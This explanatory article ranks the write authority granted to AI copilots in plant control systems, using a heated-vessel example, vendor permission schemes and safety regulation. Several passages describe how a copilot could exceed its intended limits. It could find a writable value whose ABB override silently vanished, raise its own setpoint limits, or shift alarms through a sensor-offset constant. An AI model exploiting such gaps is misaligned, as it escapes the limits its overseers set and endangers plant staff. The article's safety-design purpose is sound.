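# Levels of write authority for AI copilots in plant control, from bounded setpoints to control-logic downloads

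## How a plant is controlled and what a write changes

A distributed control system (DCS) is the network of controllers, operator screens and engineering stations that runs a process plant, such as a refinery, chemical works or power station. It keeps temperatures, pressures, flows and levels near their targets. People direct it through writes, which are changes to any value, setting or program it holds. Vendors now offer operators and control engineers AI assistants called copilots, usually built on a language model. Some copilots only read plant data, while others are also allowed to write to the DCS.

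Write authority is the set of writes that the system allows a person or program to make. It has four tiers: setpoints, controller tuning, alarms and configuration, and control logic. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a plant is controlled.

### The parts of the system

In its 2023 guide to securing industrial control equipment, NIST, the US standards institute, describes a distributed control system (DCS) as a supervisory level above a group of local controllers. Each local controller repeatedly reads its sensors, calculates a correction and sends it to valves, motors or switches, at intervals from milliseconds to minutes. The supervisory level sends targets to the controllers and collects data. This division of work limits how much of the plant a single fault can affect.

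People access the controllers through two kinds of computer. At an operator station, the operator on shift watches the process, changes targets and responds to alarms. At an engineering station, control engineers write and change the controllers' programs and settings. Most plants also keep a historian, a database of past measurements.

A controller can run without either station. It keeps using the last values and program it received, so a bad value can stay in effect long after whoever wrote it has logged off.

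### One control loop, step by step

Take a vessel in which steam heats a liquid to 85 °C. It is an imaginary vessel, but an ordinary one.

A control loop consists of a measurement, a controller and a valve or drive that together hold one process value near its target, the setpoint. On the vessel, a thermometer sends the temperature to a controller. The controller subtracts the reading from the setpoint of 85 °C and uses the difference to calculate how much steam the vessel should get. The steam flow changes, the liquid warms or cools, and the cycle repeats with the next reading.

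For the calculation most controllers use the PID algorithm (proportional, integral, derivative), by far the most common one according to the textbook chapter *PID Control*:

u = Kc [ e + (1/Ti) ∫ e dt + Td de/dt ]

- u is the controller output, on the vessel a steam flow in kg/h.
- e is the error, the setpoint minus the measurement.
- Kc is the gain, which decides how much output each degree of error produces.
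- ∫ e dt is the running total of the error over time t, and Ti, the integral time, decides how fast that total counts.
- de/dt is the rate at which the error is changing, and Td, the derivative time, decides how much that rate counts.

Suppose Kc is 20 kg/h per °C, Ti is 10 minutes and Td is 1 minute, and a batch of cold feed has just cooled the vessel to 83 °C. The error is 2 °C. The proportional term immediately adds 40 kg/h. The integral term adds 4 kg/h for every minute the error stays at 2 °C, so it takes 10 minutes, the integral time, to add another 40 kg/h. Once the liquid is warming by half a degree a minute, the derivative term subtracts 10 kg/h. It extends the present trend of the error in a straight line, one derivative time ahead, so the controller reduces its output earlier.

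Without the integral term, the vessel would normally settle short of its setpoint, because a purely proportional controller gives extra steam only while an error remains. *PID Control* shows a simulation with a gain of 1 in which the output makes only half of the requested change. With the integral term, the vessel can settle only at the setpoint, as long as the valve has travel left, because any lasting error would keep adding to the running total and so keep changing the steam flow. At a steady 85 °C, the error is zero and the integral term alone sets the steam flow to what the vessel needs, say 600 kg/h.

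Tuning means setting Kc, Ti and Td. These values often can't be copied from one make of controller to another. Many controllers use a "series" form of the equation, in which the integral and derivative parts affect each other. Setting Kc to 20, Ti to 8 minutes and Td to 2 minutes in a series controller is equivalent to setting them to 25, 10 minutes and 1.6 minutes in the equation above. The sign of the error also varies. *Empirical Process Control*, a tutorial from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), defines the error as measurement minus setpoint.

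### Cascade control

The temperature controller on the vessel sends its output to a second controller, which uses it as its setpoint. The second controller measures the steam flow and moves the steam valve until the flow matches that setpoint. This is called cascade control, with the temperature loop as the outer loop and the flow loop as the inner one.

Smith (2010), in *Advanced Process Control*, simulates a reactor similar to the vessel, with a temperature controller that sets a flow of cooling water. The water valve sticks by 2%, a common fault. When the temperature controller acts directly on the valve, the reactor temperature swings around its setpoint roughly every 45 minutes. With a flow controller in between, the water flow still swings, about every 1.3 minutes, but the reactor is too slow to follow and its temperature shows no visible deviation. The valve wears faster in this second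 arrangement.

The flow controller also corrects for changes in supply pressure before they affect the reactor. It cannot correct for warmer cooling water, because a flow meter does not measure temperature. Similarly, the inner loop on the heated vessel corrects for a drop in steam pressure within seconds, while the temperature controller has to correct for the cold feed.

All this requires the inner loop to be faster than the outer loop. In Smith's simulation, the integral time is 3 seconds for the inner flow controller and 30 minutes for the outer temperature controller.

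### Controller modes

The mode of a controller decides where its setpoint and its output come from. Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000), a manual for control functions that run inside networked field instruments, defines the four that matter most:

| Mode | Source of the setpoint | Source of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | none in use | the operator |
| Automatic | the operator | the PID equation |
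| Cascade | another controller or function in the control system | the PID equation |
| Remote cascade | an outside program | the PID equation |

In normal operation, the vessel's temperature controller is in automatic and its flow controller is in cascade. The natural way to let a copilot move the temperature setpoint by itself is to put the temperature controller in remote cascade. If the copilot stops responding, the controller can return to a local mode on its own, which engineers call shedding. Rosemount also lists a remote-output mode, in which an outside program supplies the controller's output, with no PID calculation between the program and the valve.

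Names for controller modes vary. Smith uses "remote" for plain cascade, so a reader can't tell from the word alone whether an outside computer is in charge.

A controller's mode also determines whether a write has any effect. Suppose an operator has taken the flow controller out of cascade and is setting the steam flow by hand. The temperature controller's output then follows the flow setpoint instead of setting it, so that returning to cascade causes no jump. A new temperature setpoint has no effect on the steam until the operator restores the cascade, perhaps hours later, and some systems will have overwritten it with the measured temperature by then. The lack of an immediate response therefore doesn't show that a write was harmless.

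### Alarms and the safety system

The industry standard ISA-18.2, as quoted in Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), defines an alarm as a sound or visible signal that tells the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". *Alarm Management*, a primer from the safety consultancy exida, explains that this excludes messages for the maintenance department and notices that a pump has stopped during normal operation. An alarm therefore protects the plant only if a person notices it and acts.

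The safety system is separate equipment that shuts the process down at a fixed trip point, whatever the DCS does. NIST describes it as sensors, logic, and valves or switches that bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Designers traditionally kept it physically apart from the control system. Some newer products combine the two or let them communicate, so their separation needs checking before anyone relies on it.

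The vessel has a safety system of the traditional kind, with its own thermometer and its own shut-off valve on the steam line. Its temperatures line up as follows:

| Temperature | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 75 °C | lowest setpoint the temperature controller accepts |
| 85 °C | normal setpoint |
| 88 °C | highest setpoint the temperature controller accepts |
| 92 °C | high alarm |
| 98 °C | safety trip: the steam shuts off |

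The gap between the alarm and the trip gives the operator time to respond. If a fault warms the liquid by 1 °C a minute, the operator has six minutes. The setpoint, its two limits and the alarm are all values in the DCS, and a user with sufficient privileges can change any of them. Only the trip point is stored in other equipment.

### Configuration, control logic and downloads

Configuration means the settings that decide which signal a controller reads and over what range, in which direction it acts, and where its limits and alarms are set. Modern systems keep many controller settings together. The PID function in Rosemount's manual has a single list of 75 numbered parameters, including the setpoint, the setpoint limits, the three tuning constants, the alarm limits and the action to take when an outside program stops communicating.

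Some of the entries matter more than they appear to. One option sets whether a rising measurement raises or lowers the output. On the vessel, a rising temperature has to reduce the steam, and if the option were set the wrong way, the controller would add heat when the vessel overheated. Rosemount allows a change to that option only while the controller is in manual or out of service. Alarm priorities run from 0 to 15, and the system recognises a condition with priority 1 but does not report it to the operator.

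Control logic is the program a controller runs. It contains the PID calculations, along with sequences, timers, and interlocks. An interlock forbids an action unless a condition holds. For example, one interlock on the vessel keeps the steam valve shut unless the agitator, the motor-driven stirrer, is turning.

Engineers write and edit this program at the engineering station, but their changes don't affect the plant until they download the new or altered program, which loads it into the controller. Many controllers have a key switch that controls whether downloads are allowed, and NIST advises leaving the key in the "Run" position except during programming. A copilot that can start the download therefore has authority over control logic, while one that only drafts logic for an engineer to review does not, however much of the program it writes.

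### What a copilot reads and what it may write

Copilots now exist for both plant operators and engineers. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) covers agents from Emerson, a large control-system vendor, which says they let operators resolve issues more quickly. Automation World's *Using AI In Large-Scale Control System Migrations* (2026) describes AI taking over repetitive work when a plant replaces its control system, while engineers stay responsible for validation and technical decisions.

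A copilot that only reads plant data can still cause damage, but only if a person acts on its output. It may misread a trend or invent a cause, and an operator may believe it, though the operator can check another instrument first. A read-only copilot also doesn't need a connection into the plant network. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partner agencies in several countries, favors designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI without giving it persistent access to the network. Its monitoring example is a maintenance predictor with read-only access.

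Writing removes the person from the path, or leaves them only an approval button. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it, and advises that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. That is sound as a general warning, but "directly influences control" covers a wide range of writes. Here is one from each tier on the heated vessel:

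| Tier | The write | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoints | raise the temperature setpoint from 85 to 87 °C | the liquid settles 2 °C hotter |
| Tuning | double the temperature controller's gain, from 20 to 40 kg/h per °C | the target stays at 85 °C, but the controller reacts twice as strongly to the next disturbance and may start to oscillate |
| Alarms and configuration | move the high alarm from 92 to 97 °C | the process does not change, but in a fault the operator gets the alarm 1 °C before the trip instead of 6 °C |
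| Control logic | download a program without the agitator rule | nothing visible happens until the agitator stops, and then steam can go on heating liquid that nothing is stirring |

The temperature trend on the operator's screen would show the first of these within the hour but might not show the other three for weeks.

A plant's network does not necessarily treat a setpoint change differently from a download. On the fieldbus networks in Rosemount's manual, measurements travel on a fixed schedule, and user-initiated changes travel in the gaps between them. The manual puts setpoint, mode and tuning changes in the same class of message as uploads and downloads.

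## What makes one write a greater authority than another

Writes have to be ranked by which ones the control system accepts from an account and by what those writes make possible afterwards, because network traffic doesn't show their relative authority.

### An exact definition

In every write, an account sends a value to a target. For example, the copilot's account writes 87 °C to the vessel's temperature setpoint. An account's write authority is the set of writes that the system would carry out if the account requested them now.

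Instructions to a copilot don't reduce its write authority. If the copilot's prompt forbids changes to alarm limits but its account can make them, the copilot has authority over alarm limits.

The word "now" matters because the set varies with the state of the plant. Siemens' *APL Operator Guide (V9.0 SP3)* (2019), a manual for the operator screens of the company's PCS 7 control system, lists three symbols that can appear beside a value. A green check mark means the operator can change the value, and a red cross means the operator's permissions forbid it. A gray check mark means the operator can't change it at this time because of the process, so it can turn green without any change to the permissions.

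An account may also be able to enlarge its own authority. Suppose the copilot can write both a temperature setpoint and the setpoint's upper limit, which is 88 °C. It can't write a setpoint of 110 °C at first, but it can after raising the limit to 120 °C.

To allow for this, let A(s) be the set of writes the system accepts from an account under settings s. The account's extended authority is the union of A(s) over every s the account can reach through its own permitted writes. One account outranks another if its extended authority contains all of the other's and more. In the example, the 88 °C limit restricts A(s) under the current settings but not the extended authority.

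### Six tests, and why the limits come first

Six questions help to rank a write. The answers below are for typical writes on the heated vessel.

| Test | Setpoints | Tuning | Alarms and configuration | Control logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which limits still stand? | all of them | all of them, but the temperature may swing past them | the safety trip, and any interlock that doesn't use the altered signal | only those outside the DCS, such as the safety trip |
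| How much of the plant does it reach? | one loop and whatever that loop feeds | one loop and the loops it disturbs | every function that uses the altered signal or limit | everything the controller runs |
| How soon could harm follow? | minutes to hours | at the next disturbance | seconds for a reversed controller, months for an alarm limit | from the moment of the download to the next rare fault |
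| Would an operator notice? | usually, on the trend | once the loop oscillates | often not until an alarm fails to come | often not until the altered part runs |
| Does it persist? | until the next setpoint change | until someone retunes the loop | until someone checks the settings | until the next download |
| How easily can someone undo it? | type in the old value and wait for the liquid | re-enter the old constants, if anyone recorded them | re-enter the old settings, if anyone recorded them | download the earlier version, possibly with the process stopped |

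The tests can rank the same two writes differently. Writing a setpoint of 88 °C starts to heat the liquid within seconds, while moving a high alarm from 92 to 97 °C has no effect until a fault occurs. The setpoint write ranks higher by speed, but the alarm write ranks higher by how likely an operator is to miss it. One test has to take precedence, and the best candidate is whether a write can change the limits that bind the writes below it.

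The other five answers depend on whether the account can move its own limit. As long as the setpoint has to stay between 75 and 88 °C, an engineer can work out the worst case once, in advance, for any user of that account, by holding the vessel at 88 °C, letting cold feed and steam-pressure faults occur, and seeing how far the temperature rises and how long the operator has to respond. That analysis applies equally to a careful operator, a confused copilot and an intruder who has stolen the copilot's password. It stops applying once the account can move the limit, because the account could then choose a setpoint above 88 °C.

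A write can defeat a limit by changing its value, by changing the measurement that the controller compares with it, or by removing the part of the program that makes the comparison. Writes to configuration and control logic rank high because they can do all three.

Tuning fits awkwardly because doubling the gain leaves every limit where it was. But if the loop then swings by 5 °C either side of a setpoint of 88 °C, the liquid peaks at 93 °C, above the high alarm, even though the setpoint never left its permitted range. Retuning can therefore make the setpoint limits less effective at holding down the temperature. This puts tuning above setpoints, though the case is weaker than it is for configuration.

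The tiers rank writes by permission, not by damage. A permitted rise of 3 °C in a reactor close to a runaway reaction can do far more harm than a disabled alarm on a tank of cooling water, so nobody should use the tiers to compare writes on different equipment. The other five tests are useful for that. The limits test also assumes that someone chose the limits well. If 88 °C is already too hot, the setpoint tier is dangerous even with every limit in place.

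### How control systems already grade authority

Vendors began separating these writes long before copilots existed. ABB's *System 800xA Administration and Security* (2013), for version 5.1 of the company's control system, sets out a scheme with two halves. Each value has a required permission, each user group has granted permissions, and a write goes through only if the two match. These are the defaults that bear on the four tiers:

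| Permission | What it covers | Group that holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | setpoints, manual outputs, changes of controller mode | Operators |
| Tune | PID constants, filter times, alarm levels | Application Engineers |
| Configure | changes to an object's configuration | Application Engineers |
| Download | loading a controller | Application Engineers |
| Security Configure | the permissions themselves | System Engineers |

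The main division, between operating and everything else, matches the bottom of the four tiers, but the details match less well. The Operate permission also covers a controller's manual output, which amounts to writing directly to the valve. The Operators group also has the Operator Configure permission, which ABB describes only as covering "some configuration work". A plant that puts its copilot in the Operators group therefore lets it change more than setpoints. ABB also requires the same permission for changing alarm levels and PID constants, so an account that can retune a vessel's controller can also move the vessel's high alarm.

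The Security Configure permission in 800xA ranks above all four tiers by the limits test, because its holder can add permissions to an object, including ones the holder didn't already have. No copilot task in any of the tiers needs it. Members of the Administrators group don't need it either, because 800xA doesn't apply its permission checks to them.

The scheme has gaps that matter more for software than for people. If nobody has set a required permission for a property, a write to it needs only Operate. An engineer can override the requirement for a single property, and ABB's example raises one valve setting from Tune to Administrate. If someone later renames the variable in the programming tool, the override disappears without warning. ABB knows of no workaround and advises engineers to set overrides late in commissioning, when the renaming is over. An operator would probably never try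 a value that had lost its override, but a copilot working through a list of writable values may well find it.

In Emerson's DeltaV system, engineers put locks on parameters, on the fields inside parameters and on software functions, and users need the matching key to write. For instance, the parameter HI_LIM holds a high alarm limit, and its CV field holds the limit's current value. The setpoint parameter also has a CV field.

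An engineer, James, asked on Emerson's user forum how to stop operators from changing alarm limits. Locking the limit parameters had no effect, and the only lock that worked, on the CV field, also stopped operators from changing setpoints and silencing the horn. Replies, one of which quoted Emerson's documentation, explained that DeltaV checks for a lock on the field first, then for one on the parameter, and then uses a default lock. A lock named "Control" on CV therefore governs the present value of every parameter, whatever lock the parameter itself has. Operators need the Control key to change setpoints, so this single table entry also let them change alarm limits, merging two tiers of authority. James used the advice to solve the problem.

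Without such an entry, alarm limits on DeltaV reportedly share a lock with tuning. Martin v. Bergeijk, in the forum thread *Parameter Lock*, thinks HI_LIM and LO_LIM default to the Tuning lock and suggests moving them to one called Restricted Control. This is one user's recollection rather than Emerson's documentation, but ABB groups the two the same way. The grouping makes sense for human staff, since the engineer who retunes a loop often adjusts its alarms in the same visit. It suits a tuning assistant badly, because on either system a plant that wants a copilot to retune loops and leave the alarms alone has to change the defaults first.

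DeltaV's parameter locks also work by name. In the forum thread *add a security lock associated to value of the alarm priority field*, a user, MP, asked for a way to let only supervisors change the limits of critical alarms and was told that the lock cannot depend on an alarm's priority. In another thread, *Control Module Lock*, an engineer wanted to keep operators away from one valve and found that a lock on its setpoint parameter would also apply to every other valve. One suggested workaround was to permit that valve only its cascade mode. These locks can therefore separate setpoints from alarm limits, but not a harmless setpoint from a dangerous one. ABB's overrides can make that distinction. ABB's manual describes a plant where every operator may move ordinary valves, but only specially trained ones may move the emergency shutdown valves.

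Siemens' *APL Style Guide* (2012), written for engineers who build PCS 7 screens, defines three numbered levels of authority: process operation, higher-order process operation and highest-order process operation. The engineer assigns a level to each value that a user can change, and can also add an enabling signal from the controller so that a write requires both an authorized user and a suitable process state.

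Siemens's operator screens group the values differently from ABB's permissions. One view shows a PID controller's gain and times, and another shows its alarm limits and the permitted ranges of its setpoint and output. Siemens's grouping is better by the limits test, because everything in the second view bounds or monitors something else. However, each value in a view can still have its own permission level.

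WinCC OA, a software package for supervising plants, does the opposite by default. WinCC OA's *Authorization levels* describes an advanced operator level that permits both commands and changes to value ranges, while acknowledging alarms has its own level. An account at the advanced operator level can therefore give a command and also change the range the command should stay within, a combination that should be avoided under the limits test.

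These schemes also work only if someone turns them on. According to *Operating and monitoring SFCs*, a Siemens manual for step-by-step sequences, operator input is unrestricted if the plant has configured no users.

The safety system's trip point lies outside all four tiers only if nobody can write to it from the control network. Manuel, in *Restrict SIS Online Changes*, asked how to make every change to an Emerson safety system require a download. The reply was that from version 14 a plant can bar changes to trip limits while the safety controller is locked, but it has to enable this feature. Emerson's *DeltaV™ SIS Security & Networks* also describes a hardware key switch that can require a person to be physically present before any change, a requirement that no account can override.

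### Management of change

Plants use management of change to decide whether a write that permissions allow should be made. In the United States, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR, 29 CFR 1910.119) legally requires it for plants with listed chemicals above set quantities or, with some exceptions, 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid in one place.

Before a change to process chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer has to address five things:

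- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes it requires in the operating procedures
- how long it will last
- who has to authorise it

The employer must also inform and train the affected staff before the changed part starts up, and update the plant's safety information if the change makes it out of date.

The rule exempts a replacement in kind, which it defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". Typically, this means swapping a part, such as the vessel's failed thermometer, for another of the same specification. The definition suits hardware better than settings. If the specification of the temperature loop gives a range for the gain, say 15 to 25 kg/h per °C, a plant could reasonably treat a change from 20 to 22 as a replacement in kind and a change to 40 as a managed change. If the specification does not cover tuning, as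 many probably do not, the definition cannot be used to decide whether a new gain is exempt.

A guidance appendix to the rule sorts the other tiers more clearly. Operators need the freedom to work within the established limits on pressure, temperature and flow, and any operation outside those limits requires a management-of-change review. Its examples of equipment changes include revisions to computer programs and changes to alarms and interlocks. So setpoint moves inside the limits need no review, alarm and logic changes do, and the guidance doesn't mention tuning. The regulators made this division without AI in mind, and it is close to the one that results from the limits test.

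The guidance also warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes, and it asks employers to set a time limit on them and then confirm that the equipment is back in its original condition. This matters when a copilot temporarily raises an alarm limit to quiet a nuisance alarm, because the new value outlasts the session and the copilot may have no record of it in the next one.

The rule doesn't make the control system wait for the review. An account with ABB's Tune permission can move the vessel's high alarm in a few seconds, whether or not anyone has filled in the form. ABB's system can partly enforce the review. An engineer can require double authentication for a particular value, so that a write also needs approval from someone who holds the Approve permission. A copilot then can't skip the review, provided that its own account lacks Approve and the approver checks the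 change before approving it.

### Roles under IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is the international series of security standards for industrial control systems. Part 3-3 requires a system to be able to enforce its users' authorisations in a way that supports least privilege, which means each user gets only the rights their task needs. The requirement becomes stricter with the security level, which runs from 1 to 4. At level 1 it covers only human users. From level 2 it also covers software processes and devices, and the system must be able to map permissions to roles, such as operator or tuning engineer, instead of to named individuals. Level 4 adds dual approval for actions that could seriously affect the process.

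A copilot is a software process, and a system that meets only level 1 may be unable to restrict it separately from the person or service whose login it uses. From level 2, a plant can give the copilot its own role, with fewer rights than any human role. The standard requires a means of enforcing those rights but leaves the plant to decide which writes the role should allow.

Roles alone can also be too coarse. The U.S. Department of Energy's *RBAC Driven Least Privilege Architecture for Control Systems* (RBAC is role-based access control), a project sheet last updated in 2012, describes work with Honeywell on rights that depend on the role, the operating mode and the device. Under such a scheme, a copilot could adjust the vessel's setpoint in steady production but lose that right during start-up, when the usual limits may not suit the process. The sheet also reports that many control devices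 of the time could not enforce least privilege and that some had a single password shared by all users, which is a reason to check older equipment before relying on roles.

### A ladder or a partial order

If the comparison covers only the writes an account can make directly, the tiers form a partial order, in which some pairs can be ranked and others can't, rather than a ladder, in which each tier includes everything below it. By default, ABB's Application Engineers may retune, configure and download, but they lack the Operate permission, so they can't enter a new setpoint. Operators can enter setpoints but can't do the rest, so neither group's permissions include all of the other's.

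Comparing effects on the plant gives a different ranking. An account with authority over control logic can download a program that writes any setpoint, constant or limit in the controller, so it ranks above the other three. An account that can configure signals may be unable to enter a setpoint of 87 °C, but if the setpoint is 85 °C, it can make the thermometer read 2 °C low and the liquid will settle at 87 °C. Many controllers calculate in percent of the measuring range, and in these, narrowing the range also raises the effective gain. Signal configuration therefore ranks above both setpoints and tuning.

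Neither setpoint authority nor tuning authority ranks above the other, despite the earlier case for putting tuning higher, because no choice of tuning constants gives the vessel a new target. Authority over alarm limits alone belongs at the same level, since it lets a copilot remove a warning but not move anything in the process. The higher levels of authority are therefore ranked in order above several permissions that are not ranked against each other.

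A write at the lowest level of authority can still affect many loops, as when a copilot loads a batch recipe. A recipe is a list of steps for making one batch of product. It might start the vessel's agitator, hold 80 °C for 20 minutes, hold 87 °C for another 40 and then drain the vessel. A copilot that loads an approved recipe makes one request, and dozens of setpoint changes follow over the next hour, possibly on several vessels. Ranked by the number of loops affected, this would be far above doubling one controller's gain, but under the limits test it is still a setpoint write because every target has to fit the limits in the controllers. It can still go badly wrong if the copilot loads the recipe for a different product, because each setpoint is permitted but the combination is wrong for what is in the vessel.

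Someone editing a recipe can change the order of its steps, which is a kind of programming. If the recipe also sets alarm limits, the editor has authority over those too. Vendors treat editing recipes and running batches as separate activities. Siemens' *GMP Engineering Manual* (2022), for plants under pharmaceutical rules, puts the creation of master recipes in a different part of the software from the control of running batches. ABB has a separate Batch Configure permission, which no group has by default.

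The other hard case looks trivial. Suppose the vessel's temperature signal passes through a calculation block, a small piece of control logic that adds a correction to the thermometer's reading. The correction is 0 °C, and a copilot changes it to −5 °C. It has written one number, and neither the program nor any limit has changed. The trend shows a sudden dip and a recovery, much like the effect of cold feed. From then on, every function that uses the reading is wrong by the same amount:

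| | Value in the DCS | True temperature of the liquid |
|---|---|---|
| Normal setpoint | 85 °C | 90 °C |
| Highest permitted setpoint | 88 °C | 93 °C |
| High alarm | 92 °C | 97 °C |
| Safety trip, on its own thermometer | not in the DCS | 98 °C |

If a fault warms the liquid by 1 °C a minute, the operator now has one minute between the alarm and the trip instead of six. This write counts as configuration under the limits test because it shifted the setpoint limits and the alarm together. Yet the constant looks like a tuning value, and the Operate permission would be enough to change it on an ABB system where nobody had set a specific permission for it. The same constant would be harmless in a block that only feeds the monthly steam report. The tier of a write therefore depends on what the value connects to, which its name and type don't reveal.

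A plant can use the tiers to decide how much review a kind of write needs, but once an engineer has traced what each value affects, it is safer to grant a copilot a list of specific values than a whole tier. ABB warns that a complicated security configuration is itself a security problem, because it is hard to maintain and encourages shortcuts. This is a reason to avoid long lists with many exceptions, but only a weak objection to a list of six setpoints.

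## Setpoint moves inside the operating envelope

Even if a copilot's account can write only six setpoints, its safety depends on the range of values it can enter for each one. Engineers derive those ranges from the operating envelope, the process conditions under which they intend the plant to run.

### The limits that make up the envelope

The envelope has several boundaries, one outside another, and different people set them on different evidence. The upper boundaries on the heated vessel might look like this:

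| Boundary | Temperature | Who usually sets it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the normal range | 89 °C | process engineers | product quality, energy use, past operation |
| Standard integrity limit | 90 °C | corrosion and inspection specialists | how fast the vessel's materials degrade |
| High alarm | 92 °C | process engineers and operators | how long an operator needs to respond |
| Safe operating limit | 95 °C | process safety engineers | studies of what could happen beyond it |
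| Safety trip | 98 °C | safety-system engineers | how fast the worst fault heats the liquid, and how much heat still arrives after the steam shuts off |
| Design limit | 120 °C | the vessel's designer | the strength of the metal |

The highest setpoint the controller accepts, 88 °C, is 1 °C below the top of the normal range because the liquid's temperature always varies slightly around its setpoint. Some plants put the safe operating limit at the trip point instead of below it.

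The 90 °C limit is an integrity operating window (IOW), which protects the equipment rather than the product. RP 584, a recommended practice from the American oil industry's standards body (API, 2021), uses the term for limits on pressure, temperature and similar variables. Operating outside these limits for a predetermined period can affect the equipment's integrity.

RP 584 defines three types of limit: critical, standard and informational. Beyond a critical limit, the equipment could deteriorate rapidly, so the operator must bring the process back immediately, according to Chemical Engineering's *Implementing integrity operating window program*. A standard limit allows more time, but Inspenet, an industry knowledge site, explains that exceeding it for long enough speeds up damage or starts a new kind. Informational limits are mainly for specialists, such as corrosion engineers, who use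 them to follow slow trends.

According to Inspectioneering's *Integrity Operating Windows an Integral Part of Asset Integrity* (2025), engineers base the normal zone on the original design intent, what the materials can withstand and how the equipment behaves in service. At the safe operating limit, Inspectioneering's *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment* (2024) calls for immediate action and an engineering assessment.

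Sites define operating limits differently. A contributor to a discussion published by AFPM, the US refiners' association, found that some refineries equate integrity operating windows (IOWs) with safe operating limits and require an immediate response, while others allow 24 to 48 hours to respond to a critical limit. An engineer who copies "critical" limits from one site's spreadsheet into another site's copilot could therefore get the required response time badly wrong.

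An ordinary setpoint limit also can't enforce a window's time limit, because it only compares each requested value with a fixed number. Suppose an engineer raised the vessel's upper setpoint limit to 91 °C because an hour at that temperature does no harm. A copilot could then hold the vessel at 91 °C for months. The simplest remedy is to keep the highest allowed setpoint below the standard limit, as on the vessel.

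The evidence behind a limit can also go out of date. If the plant switches to a more acidic feed, 90 °C may be too hot for the vessel's walls even though every number in the DCS is unchanged.

LNS Research's *Autonomous Operations*, an industry analyst's guide, would let an AI agent act by itself only when the process is inside its safe envelope and the agent's training data cover the situation. Conventional control would take over at the edge of this region. The guide has no plant data to support this, but separating the two conditions is useful. A DCS can check whether the vessel is below 88 °C, but it has no measurement of whether the copilot's training data cover the current feed.

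### From 85 to 87 °C

Suppose the vessel is steady at 85 °C with 600 kg/h of steam when a copilot writes a setpoint of 87 °C. The value is within the permitted range, so the temperature controller accepts it. The error jumps from zero to 2 °C, and the proportional term immediately raises the steam flow setpoint by 40 kg/h to 640 kg/h. The flow controller opens the steam valve within seconds.

The PID equation as written would also react to the jump itself. In a controller that recalculates every second, the error would appear to change at 120 °C a minute, and the derivative term would raise the steam demand by 2,400 kg/h for one second. Most controllers can avoid this "derivative kick" by calculating the derivative from the measurement alone, which a setpoint write doesn't change.

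As the liquid warms, the proportional term shrinks and the integral term makes up more of the controller's output. If the feed arrives at 25 °C and nearly all the heat goes into warming it, each degree of warming takes 10 kg/h of steam, so the vessel settles at 87 °C with a steam flow of 620 kg/h.

The setpoint write leaves the rest of the protection in place. The controller still cuts the steam when the liquid gets too warm, even if the copilot crashes a minute later. The alarm stays at 92 °C and the trip at 98 °C.

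The move uses up some margin. If a fault starts to warm the liquid by 1 °C a minute, the alarm comes after five minutes instead of seven. At the highest permitted setpoint, it would come after four. But the operator still has six minutes between the alarm and the trip, because the setpoint doesn't change the temperature at which either occurs.

That holds only for an alarm at a fixed temperature. Many controllers offer a deviation alarm, which sounds when the measurement differs too much from the setpoint. If the vessel's only alarm were set to 3 °C above the setpoint, the copilot's write would have raised the alarm threshold from 88 to 90 °C. The trip has its own thermometer, but the controller and the alarm share one, so a single faulty reading can defeat both. Limits on one setpoint also don't rule out a dangerous combination with another.

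### Valve positions and controller modes

An operator's screen usually shows a controller's setpoint, output and mode together, and ABB's Operate permission covers all three. Changes to output and mode need separate treatment because they can disable the controller.

Suppose the steam valve is 40% open at 600 kg/h and each further percentage point adds 15 kg/h. A copilot puts the flow controller in manual and writes a valve position of 49%. The steam flow rises to 735 kg/h and stays there, however hot the liquid gets. Each extra 10 kg/h eventually heats the vessel by one degree, so this nine-point change would bring it to 98.5 °C, which is enough to trip it. With the controller in automatic, no permitted temperature setpoint would cause a trip by itself.

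A limit on the setpoint works better than a limit on the valve position because it applies to the temperature itself and lets the controller adjust the valve to suit the feed. With normal feed, the valve can open no further than 42% without heating the liquid above 88 °C. But if the feed cools to 15 °C, the vessel needs 700 kg/h to stay at 85 °C, which takes a valve position of about 47%. Raising the valve limit to 47% would be unsafe, because with normal feed that position would heat the liquid to 95.5 °C, beyond the safe operating limit.

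If the copilot puts the temperature controller in manual instead, its output is a steam flow, and the flow controller still corrects for changes in steam pressure. However, only the operator or the safety trip can then correct the temperature.

A mode change can have the same effect without any process value to check. If the copilot moves the flow controller from cascade to automatic, the steam stays at 600 kg/h and the trend looks normal until a disturbance. If the feed then warms from 25 to 35 °C, the liquid climbs from 85 to 95 °C because the temperature controller no longer adjusts the steam flow.

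Switching a controller back to automatic can be dangerous too. An operator may have put the loop in manual because a technician was working on the valve. A copilot that restores the normal mode could move the valve while the technician's hands are on it.

A copilot that only needs to adjust a target should have write access only to the setpoint of a controller that an operator has already put in the right mode. The copilot can request a change of mode or valve position, but a person should make the change.

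### The AI that moves valves at ENEOS Materials

An AI controller has been writing valve positions for more than four years at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, run by the synthetic rubber maker ENEOS Materials. A distillation tower there separates butadiene, a raw material, from substances with similar boiling points. The tower's liquid level has to stay steady while the process recovers as much waste heat as possible. Conventional control couldn't do both, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

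The controller uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the best score. Yokogawa, the control-system vendor, developed the algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Yokogawa (2022) distinguishes three jobs for AI in a plant: setting valves directly, entering setpoints for existing loops, and suggesting setpoints to operators. At Yokkaichi the AI sets valves directly, so it falls outside the setpoint tier.

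The program learned on a simulator, and engineers compared its behaviour with past and live plant data. For six months, operators reviewed its proposed valve settings and typed in the ones they accepted. It then ran the two valves by itself for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of testing, during which it used 40% less steam than manual control.

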